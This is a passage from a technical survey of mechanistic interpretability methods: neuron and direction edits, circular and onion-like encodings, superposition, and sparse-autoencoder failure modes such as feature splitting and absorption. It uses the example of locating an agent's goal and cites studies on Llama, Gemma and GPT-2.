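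Like total cholesterol, the value of a neuron that mixes variables does not determine the value of each variable. Setting $h_1$ to 0.60 does not determine $p$ and $q$, because they also depend on $h_2$. If $h_2$ keeps its base value, $p$ and $q$ become 0.88 and 0.68. If the researcher copies $h_2$ as well, both become 1. In a large network, one neuron may mix hundreds of variables, particularly if the network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition, the subject of the next section). Editing that neuron changes all of them a little. Some of these changes may have opposite effects on behaviour, and averaging over many inputs can then hide them, as in the trial.

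Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, only the total matters for heart disease, so every way of reaching a medium total gives the same probability, 30%. Likewise, the agent in the toy network goes west whenever the sum is negative, regardless of which neuron made it negative. But different ways of changing the sum can have different side effects. Copying only the sum turned (4, 2) into (0, −2) and left the difference, which carries the wall distance, at 2. Changing the state to (−4, 2) instead gives the same sum but changes the difference to −6. Both edits send the agent west, but after the second it may walk into a wall.

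### Dilution

In the 20-degree example, copying one neuron at least moved $p$ 88% of the way. In a large network the share can be tiny. Suppose $V$ lies along a direction $u$ of length 1, and the source and base states differ only along $u$, by an amount $\Delta$. Neuron $i$ then differs by $u_i\Delta$, and copying it alone changes the component along $u$ by

$$u_i \times u_i\Delta = u_i^2\,\Delta.$$

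The squares $u_i^2$ add up to 1, so each is neuron $h_i$'s share of the change. For $p$, the shares are 0.94² = 0.88 for $h_1$ and 0.34² = 0.12 for $h_2$.

Each activation state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 neurons. If a variable is spread evenly over all of them, each $u_i$ is 1/64, and copying one neuron makes 1/4,096 of the change, or about 0.02%. If the behaviour switches when the variable is halfway to its new value, the researcher has to copy 2,048 neurons at once. All 4,096 single-neuron experiments would therefore produce null results, even though a single swap along $u$ would redirect the model.

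Some computations are much more concentrated than the worst case of an even spread. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that add two numbers, about 0.2% of the neurons in one block of one layer. Neurons in this kind of block are relatively likely to line up with features. But the 28 neurons form groups that each compute a different component of the sum, so editing one neuron still changes only part of the answer.

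### Variables that need several directions

A rotation is enough when the variable lies along one direction, but some variables need more than one. Suppose an agent stores its heading as the cosine and sine of its compass bearing, measured clockwise from north. North is (1, 0), east is (0, 1) and south is (−1, 0). A researcher who copies only the first coordinate from east into north gets (0, 0), which is not a heading. Copying only the second gives (1, 1), which points north-east but is longer than any real heading. Copying only the first coordinate from south into north works, because north and south have the same sine.

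Steering has a related problem, because no single steering vector produces a right turn from every heading. Adding (−1, 1) turns north into east, a right turn. Adding the same vector to south gives (−2, 1), which points roughly south-south-east, a slight left turn. If a researcher averaged the effect over all headings, the vector might appear to have no effect.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, since a researcher could study each separately. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A heading is irreducible because its cosine restricts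 what its sine can be, and the two are usually active together.

Real features only approximate this definition, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in calendar order. They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Both models did well on months (125 of 144 correct for Mistral, 143 for Llama) and moderately on weekdays (31 of 49 for Mistral, 29 for Llama).

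For the test, they fitted a probe that maps the state at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to where another day would be, and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a run with the other day. The edit usually shifted the answer more than copying only the five directions along which the states varied most.

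This is good evidence that the circle is sufficient to determine the day, but the comparison favors it somewhat. The researchers averaged out the rest of the state, which removed any other information about Monday at that site, whereas copying the five directions left the rest in place, where it could counteract the change. They averaged it out deliberately, because other parts of the state might act as a backup.

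The choice of plane also mattered. Editing Mistral 7B at layer 6 with a circle fitted at layer 8 left the model with almost no preference between the original day and the new one. A plane from a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions, worked about as well at layer 6 as at layer 8. The fitted circle may have captured details of layer 8 that did not carry over to neighbouring layers.

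#### Curves

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters in a line of text. The model can continue a text of fixed width and break its lines in the right places, so it must keep track of this count. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). But when the researchers averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six directions to capture 95% of the variation, though a single number would seem to need only one.

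A spiral staircase shows how both results can be true. Height increases with every step, so the step can be worked out from the height. But moving a person up five steps also requires turning them around the central column, because raising them straight up leaves them in mid-air. Likewise, steering along the probe's direction may produce a state that does not correspond to any count.

Gurnee and colleagues think the model represents counts on a curve because neighbouring counts would be too hard to tell apart along a single direction, while a separate direction for each of 150 counts would take up too much room. Their edits support the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing its main directions did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the six-dimensional component with its average for other counts, which changed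 whether the model broke the line. They made this edit in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six characters lower to keep the two consistent.

#### Shapes that mislead

A researcher who edits a circle may be editing the wrong thing, because a model can have a circle without using it for the task. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but got only 8 of the 49 weekday arithmetic questions right, so it evidently doesn't use its weekday circle to do this arithmetic well. Feucht and colleagues found a more surprising case in Llama-3.1-8B, which can do the arithmetic and also has a circle of months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating halfway around the circle.

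They showed this by copying the sum between different kinds of questions. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an addition problem, the model never named a month and gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting an odd variant in which it answered 114 instead of 14). The sum appears at layer 18, but at the token where the model answers, researchers can reliably find a circle of months only from about layer 22. A researcher who looked for a position on that circle at layer 18 would have found nothing to edit, even though the model had already done the addition.

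The model distributes the sum across several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much like a set of remainders. The number 14 has remainders 0, 4 and 4, while 15 has remainders 1, 0 and 5. Changing only the period-10 circle from 14 to 15 leaves the circles with periods 2 and 5 at their old values, and no number fits that combination. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer by setting several circles together, but only after multiplying the circles' size by ten. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

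A follow-up by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, suggests the same. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on month questions with offsets of up to 95 months. The model answered 36.3% correctly, and 71.9% after extra training. The training had made the circles cleaner, so they copied only the relevant circles from the trained model into the original. This raised accuracy to just 37.3%, no more than copying a random subspace of the same size did. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The circles took up 14 dimensions, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

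Unlike a goal, an improvement in accuracy is not a single variable, and the trained model may have improved in several ways at once. Still, the researchers had a well-tested account of how the model encodes numbers, and editing exactly that encoding had almost no effect.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays on the circle behave more like seven separate states than like points in continuous time. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle also represented the time of day. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state of Llama-3.1-8B around the ring at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days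 were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state along the ring also had almost no effect on which hour the model predicted.

Even an edit in the right plane can fail if it is too small. Moving Monday 10 degrees towards Tuesday would probably leave a state that the later layers still process as Monday. If a model stores its goal as one of several separate states, a researcher who makes only small edits may see no change and stop just before the edits are large enough to switch the behaviour.

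### Non-linear encoding

The circles and curves are all linear in the sense that each lies inside a flat subspace, and copying the whole subspace copies the variable. Engels and colleagues make this distinction when they call their circles multi-dimensional but linear. A variable with no subspace of its own is a harder case.

Suppose a network stores three digits, 4, 7 and 2, in one neuron as the number 0.472. No direction holds the middle digit alone, because the state has only one direction, and copying the neuron's value replaces all three digits. Changing the 7 to a 3 means subtracting 0.04, and changing it to a 9 means adding 0.02, so the right edit depends on both the current digit and the new one. Reading the middle digit is also awkward, because one has to remove the first digit beforehand, which contributes more to the number.

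Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found something similar in real networks. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. In the smallest networks, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the size of its vector shows its position. The researchers call these onion representations because the network reads them by peeling off the largest layer, then the next. They had expected to find a separate subspace for each position.

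The researchers tried three ways to replace one symbol in the stored sequence. The first edit swapped the subspace corresponding to a single position, and the second swapped subspaces corresponding to pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third, the onion edit, subtracted the old symbol and added the new one at the scale for that position. The table shows how often each edit worked.

| Neurons in the network | Subspace for one position | Subspaces for pairs | Onion edit |
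|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The 64-neuron network repeats 97% of sequences without an error, so it does store the individual symbols, but a researcher who looked only for subspaces would have concluded that it doesn't. A linear probe and a small non-linear network would have supported that mistake, because neither could recover the sequence in one step. Probes that removed one symbol at a time recovered it.

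The search method found subspaces in networks of the same size that produced their output differently, so the method does not seem to be at fault. The small networks probably use an onion because they lack room for enough separate directions. Storing thirty symbols in nine positions would take hundreds of distinguishable directions, while an onion needs only thirty, used at a different scale for each position.

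The onion edit's success is less informative than its failure would have been, because the edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can approximate that encoding closely enough to work. The strongest evidence for onions in the small networks is therefore both results together with the probes. The researchers did not test whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also learn onions.

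#### Othello and the choice of variable

Sometimes an encoding looks non-linear only because the researcher is probing for a slightly different variable from the one the network encodes. The best-known case is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs. The network receives only lists of moves, not the state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did much better than linear ones, which suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly.

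Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, up from 75% with the old ones. Non-linear probes had reached 98.7% with the old labels.

The labels matter so much because the players alternate. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If black is about to move, +1 means black, and if white is about to move, +1 means white. The colour is therefore the product of the stored value and whose turn it is. A non-linear probe can learn this product, but a linear probe cannot multiply, so the two meanings cancel out over many turns.

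Edits would cancel out too, because pushing every state in the same "black" direction would make the disc blacker on half the turns and whiter on the other half. When Nanda and colleagues pushed along the "mine" and "yours" directions instead, the network's predictions mostly matched the altered board, and the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10. An older, more complicated edit based on the non-linear probe did about as well, at 0.12. The original researchers could therefore already change the board, but a simpler description of the same variable was available.

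The equivalent for a navigating agent would be a goal stored as "to my left" or "to my right". A researcher looking for "east" or "west" would face the same problem, since east is on the right of an agent facing north and on the left of one facing south. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem in the line-breaking study, where they initially made little progress with probes and interchange interventions. They later realised that their probes had targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width.

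For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that the claim "this network represents features linearly" is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The survey distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Onion and circular representations are evidence against the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, and it gives little reason to think that any particular goal lies along a direction.

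#### Language models

It is unclear how often pretrained language models use encodings that are non-linear in the strict sense. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no causal variable encoded this way. Work from 2026 gives some hints.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a steering edit that, in an empty context, worked roughly as intended and pushed the model towards answering questions as though they were factual. After a conversation about chakras, the same edit pushed the model the other way. As in Othello, the meaning of a direction seems to depend on something else in the context. The model may encode factuality non-linearly, or the direction may linearly encode a different variable that happens to agree with factuality in short contexts. In either case, a researcher who averaged over both contexts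 might see little effect.

In a preliminary blog post, *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome reports something closer to a non-linear encoding. He gave Qwen3-14B stories in which several people fill containers with different drinks, then asked about one of them. The model keeps track of people by their order of appearance. A linear probe recovered this order from the name tokens with 98% accuracy, but swapping the three-dimensional subspace the probe found never changed the answer. Swapping a different three-dimensional subspace, found by gradient descent, changed it 86% of the time.

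So far this is only a case of a probe finding the wrong subspace. But at the last token of the prompt, the curve formed by the positions depended on how many people were in the story. The same point could represent one person in a story with three people and another in a story with five. The encoding of order would then be non-linear unless one also accounts for the number of people. He warns that the subspace may contain part of another representation that varies with the number of people. A better label might also make the curves line up, as it did with Othello, since the model might be tracking something like the distance from the end of the list.

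*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) provides some evidence against onion-like encodings, at least for certain concepts. It compared probes given the full activation state with probes given only the state's direction or only its length. Probes given only the direction did almost as well as those given the full state, while probes given only the length performed close to chance. The models therefore probably don't encode those concepts in the state's overall length. But an onion-like encoding depends on the relative sizes of several layers within one state, which can't be determined from its total length. The concepts were also ones that linear probes could read, whereas onion-like encodings are most likely for variables that linear probes miss.

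## Superposition and feature splitting: why one unit or one dictionary entry is rarely one variable

Rotating the axes was enough to recover both variables in the 20-degree network, because two variables shared two neurons and their directions were at right angles. Rotation stops working under superposition, when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if a network stores five features in it, some of their directions must overlap. An edit along one feature's direction then also changes the features that overlap with it, whichever axes the researcher uses.

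### Superposition, rotation and polysemantic neurons

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats rotation as a trivial kind of distributed representation, since it leaves the angles between features unchanged. He uses coloured shapes to distinguish two more interesting kinds. In composition, a network represents a red square with one feature for red and another for square. Alternatively, it can give each coloured shape its own pattern across four on-off neurons. This second code is superposition, because four neurons carry up to 16 features, just as four bits can represent 16 numbers. With this code, the network can't reliably represent two shapes at once, and usually no weighted sum of the neurons picks out everything red.

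A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition produces such neurons, but they can also arise without it. In the 20-degree network, $h_1$ responded to both $p$ and $q$ even though their directions did not overlap.

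Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models trained to have only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. A researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron therefore knows that editing it will probably change several things, but can't assume that superposition made it polysemantic.

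### Why rare features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed how superposition can arise in small networks that compress a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

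The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the first feature the direction +1 and the second −1. When only the first is active, with a value of 1, $h$ is 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network recovers both values. It fails only when both features are active, because they then partly or fully cancel.

Suppose two features share one dimension, and each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are active on only 0.25% of inputs, so sharing the dimension rarely causes an error. If the network reserved the dimension for the first feature, it would miss the second on 5% of inputs. But if both features were active on every input, sharing would always cause errors, and the network would do better to drop one.

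With more features, some overlaps produce small positive readings for absent features, which a slightly negative offset can remove. Training balances the benefit of representing another feature against the interference it causes, and this interference matters less the more rarely the features occur together.

The networks with five features and two dimensions show the same trade-off. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, distinguishes this full representation from a partial one, in which features already overlap but the network still drops some. So superposition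 doesn't guarantee that a network represents every useful feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how far its toy-model results generalise to real networks. There is reason to expect some superposition in large models because they need to represent many rare things, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Side effects of editing one feature

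We can calculate the effect of an edit exactly in the pentagon example. Suppose the five features are an agent's possible goals, in the order key, coin, lamp, door and exit. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If a state lies along another feature at an angle $\theta$ to the key direction, removing the key direction removes $\cos^2\theta$ of the state's squared length. This is about 10% for the coin and the exit, and 65% for the lamp and the door.

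Suppose also that the agent goes for whichever goal has the highest reading, where a reading is the state's component along that goal's direction. The table shows what happens to an agent that is heading for the lamp. (The door and the exit never have the highest reading.)

| Edit | Key | Coin | Lamp | Agent goes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | lamp |
| Remove the key direction | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.35 | coin |
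| Add the key direction once | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | coin |
| Add the key direction twice | 1.19 | 0.93 | −0.62 | key |

Removing the key direction sends the agent to the coin, though it should do nothing because the agent wasn't looking for a key. The edit has only damaged a different feature, but a researcher might take the result as evidence that the edited direction represented the agent's current goal.

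Adding the key direction once has the opposite problem. The researcher has found exactly the right direction, but the agent still doesn't go for the key, so measuring only how often it reaches the key gives a null result. The side effect hides the expected change, which appears only when the direction is added more strongly.

Steering is especially prone to interference between features. Superposition usually causes little interference because overlapping features are rarely active together, but steering towards a new goal while the old one is still present activates both. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by replacing the whole two-dimensional state, including the old goal.

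Side effects are typically smaller than in the pentagon. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two features might have a cosine similarity of 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). Removing one feature's direction would then remove only 1% of the other's squared length, though the same edit might do this to a great many features. The side effect could be much larger for rival goals. In the toy networks, features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, and an agent that pursues one goal at a time has features that never occur together. If two rival goals had opposite directions, removing one goal's direction would also remove the other goal completely.

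### Sparse autoencoders

Since a rotation can't separate overlapping features, researchers look for a longer list of directions than there are neurons. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on activation states from the model they are studying. Its encoder turns a state $h$ into a long list of numbers $f_i$, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder uses them to rebuild the state:

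$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Each entry $i$ in this learned dictionary is a latent, with its own direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$ that varies with the input. Ablating a latent means subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the state. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state and the second penalises activity. Without the second term, there would be many ways to rebuild each state from so many directions. The hope is that the sparsest way uses the network's own features.

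Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion states from a layer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They repeated the process on a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The median latent in one model had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is good evidence that latents are more reproducible than neurons. But SAEs are trained to reconstruct states accurately and sparsely, and that objective doesn't test whether the model uses each latent as a single variable.

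### Feature splitting

The number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent dictionary, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode readable text. A 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. The model was the same each time, so the number of latents can't be the number of base64 variables in the model.

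Suppose an SAE splits the goal "reach the key" into ten latents, each active in a different context, such as when the key is in a corridor or near a wall. If the contexts are equally common, ablating one latent can change behaviour on only a tenth of grids. Say the agent already fails to reach the key on 10% of grids, and always fails when the researcher ablates the active latent. Failures then rise from 10% to 19%. With 100 runs in each condition, this difference has a p-value of about 0.07, so a researcher using the usual 0.05 threshold would report no significant effect.

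The edit's effect looks weak because the average includes nine contexts where the edit changed nothing. If the researcher tested only grids where the latent is active, the agent would fail on all of them and the edit would look decisive. Ablating all ten latents would also reveal the goal.

Splitting can also make researchers overlook the right latents. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that affect whether a language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, speaks as its usual assistant character, as an assigned persona or as a narrator. At the tokens between turns, they considered only latents active in at least 40% of their samples, a threshold they set low to allow for splitting. Even this threshold would discard all ten latents in the key example, since each is active on only a tenth of grids.

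It is unclear whether splitting happens in the model or only in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has many narrow, similar features packed closely together, and that small dictionaries merge them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the opposite possibility, in which a dictionary has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model uses the general category.

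A successful probe wouldn't show whether the agent has one general variable for "reach the key" or ten narrow ones. Olah gives the example of a network with one neuron for each coloured shape. A linear probe could detect red by adding up the neurons for red shapes, yet he doesn't think such a network has a feature for red. Similarly, a probe could detect "reach the key" by adding up ten narrow latents. An edit might help distinguish the two cases. If the ten latents' directions share a component, the researcher can change that component alone and see whether the agent stops pursuing the key in every context. If it does, that would favour one general variable.

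### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, say splitting is not necessarily a problem, because researchers can often identify all the parts. In one of their SAEs, "starts with L" split neatly into a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. They were more worried about a related failure they call absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead.

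Researchers asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. One SAE latent, number 6510, seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell that word, and latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Latent 1085's direction overlapped with a probe's S direction about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

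Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for "short". When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 carried the first-letter information, and that the model hadn't memorised the spelling in some other part of the latent.

Training produces this because it penalizes activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activity of 2. One latent that points halfway between the directions can rebuild the same state with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent whenever that word appears and leave the general "starts with S" latent off.

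In a toy test with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

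For a goal edit, absorption is worse than splitting because the general latent looks like the whole variable. Suppose a "reach the key" latent is active on most grids, but when the key is behind a door, a "key behind a door" latent is active instead. Ablating the general latent on the grids with doors subtracts zero, so the agent still goes for the key. A researcher who knew only the latent's label might conclude that the agent pursues the key as a goal in the open but reaches it behind doors by habit.

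### Whether latents are basic units

A larger dictionary doesn't solve these problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of indivisible features. They concluded that SAEs miss some features and that some of the features they find can be broken down further.

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE trained on the same layer. In GPT-2, some inserted latents made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Others improved it by adding information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. A researcher could therefore ablate every latent in a small SAE and still miss a goal that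 the activations represent.

To test whether SAE latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the breakdowns are informative but far from complete.

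The penalty on activity can explain such combinations too. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features. But an SAE with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, can represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. A large dictionary might contain a latent for "key in the corridor" instead of separate latents for the key and the corridor. Ablating that latent could remove information about both, and the agent might then fail to reach the key simply because it no longer represents the key's location.

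Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They are unsure whether any set of basic units exists, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

### An audit of latents that point the right way

Researchers often check a latent by comparing its direction with that of a known feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested whether a latent that passes this check also responds to the feature. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Having built the network, Bal knew each one's true direction.

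Bal then trained two SAEs with 128 latents each. The good one could use up to four latents per input. The other, which Bal chose because it matched the true features poorly, could use up to 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal picked the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring sign. He presented the feature alone and ablated the latent, then switched the latent on when the feature was absent, and measured both effects at the network's output.

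In the bad SAE, 17 of the 22 chosen latents never activated for their feature, so ablating them had no effect. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to its target, above Bal's threshold of 0.90 for counting a feature as recovered, but it did not activate on any of the 500 samples. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 latents never activated, although both had similarities above 0.9999. A typical ablation in the good SAE changed the target about 169 times as much as the other features on average.

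According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold are inert in the bad SAE. That overstates the result, because 77% is 17 out of all 22 features, and only one of those 17 passed the threshold. The usual check would already have rejected the other 16.

When Bal retrained everything with deterministic settings, 3 of the 18 latents that passed were silent in the bad SAE, and 2 of 22 were silent in the good one, as before. The original bad SAE had matched only about 11% of the features, so the retrained one was evidently much better. These rates are very uncertain because each SAE was trained only once in each version.

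The silent latents in the good SAE are more informative, because better training wouldn't fix them. The toy network had stored some features as opposite pairs, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it activates for one feature in the pair and stays silent for the other. Ablating the latent did nothing to the second feature, but in one case, pushing the state backwards along the same direction affected that feature 310 times as much as the other features. Ablation and steering experiments on the same latent would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether its direction affects the second feature.

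If an agent stores east and west as opposites, a researcher who ignores the sign could choose the "east" latent to stand for west, ablate it on westward runs and get a null result. Checking that the latent is active on the test inputs before ablating it is easy and would have caught every silent latent in Bal's audit.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2. Of 83 concepts, only seven had a latent that passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven was silent. This shows the problem can occur outside toy networks, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often it does.

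### Editing groups of latents

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these failures come from treating one latent as one variable. If a dictionary splits a goal into ten latents, the researcher should edit all ten. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest group of latents that changes the country Gemma-2-2B names when copied from a run about one city into a run about another, without changing facts such as the city's language.

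The right group can be very large. Depending on the SAE, the search selected 12,900, 2,828 or 3,654 of about 65,000 latents. The groups that Hoang and colleagues linked to copying a sequence had only four or five, though they used a different selection method. The country variable also has many possible values, and each may need its own latents. But all three country groups contain more latents than the model's activation state has dimensions (2,304), so they are hard to see as a simple description of one variable. The edit is still narrower than swapping the whole state, because most latents are inactive on any given input.

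Ablating even a fairly large group of latents may not remove a behavior. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating one reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 on the prompts it was tied to, but ablating fifteen together still left 98% of answers correct. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, which is consistent with the backup heads found in the same model. This is also another case where measuring only accuracy would miss an effect that a finer measure can detect.

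Averaging over contexts can also hide a latent's effect. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the next-token scores changed. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction, especially for latents involved in copying or following rules. This is expected, because removing a copying latent should affect whichever word the model was about to copy. A goal latent would probably behave similarly. Removing it might make "up" less likely on one grid and "right" less likely on another, which is a further reason not to judge a goal by single moves.

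There is also a technical reason to be careful with both single latents and groups. An SAE never rebuilds a state perfectly, so replacing the state with an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE missed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original state:

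$$h' = h + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $f_i'$ is the new activation of latent $i$. This prevents damage from the reconstruction. But if the SAE missed part of the goal, that part stays in place and may be enough to keep the behaviour unchanged.

The best argument for SAEs may be that they can find variables nobody thought to look for. Probes need labels, so a researcher has to guess the variable first. Bricken and colleagues' SAE separated base64 strings that encode readable text from other base64 strings without labels for that distinction. For an agent with an unknown goal, a dictionary could provide candidates that a researcher would then test by other means.

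Once the researcher has a candidate, latents may not be the best thing to edit. In a benchmark reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues on controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in, steering with the average difference between ordinary activation states scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Hoang and colleagues cite a more troubling result from 2026, in which SAEs with frozen random components did about as well as fully trained ones at causal edits. If that holds up, a successful edit to a group of latents shows that the group contains enough of the variable to change behaviour, but is little evidence that the individual latents are the model's own units. The MIB benchmark tests more directly whether latents, neurons or directions from distributed alignment search best isolate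 a known variable.

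## Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

A researcher who suspects that a network uses a particular variable can train a method to find the subspace that plays that variable's role. This requires a definition of "playing the role" that an experiment can check, which causal abstraction provides.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Suppose a researcher proposes that the two-neuron agent from the first section runs a very simple algorithm. It keeps one variable, the target, which is either east or west, and it walks to the target. To compare this algorithm with the network, the researcher needs a translation between them, for example one that reads a positive sum as "east" and a negative sum as "west". Researchers call the translation an alignment map. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.)

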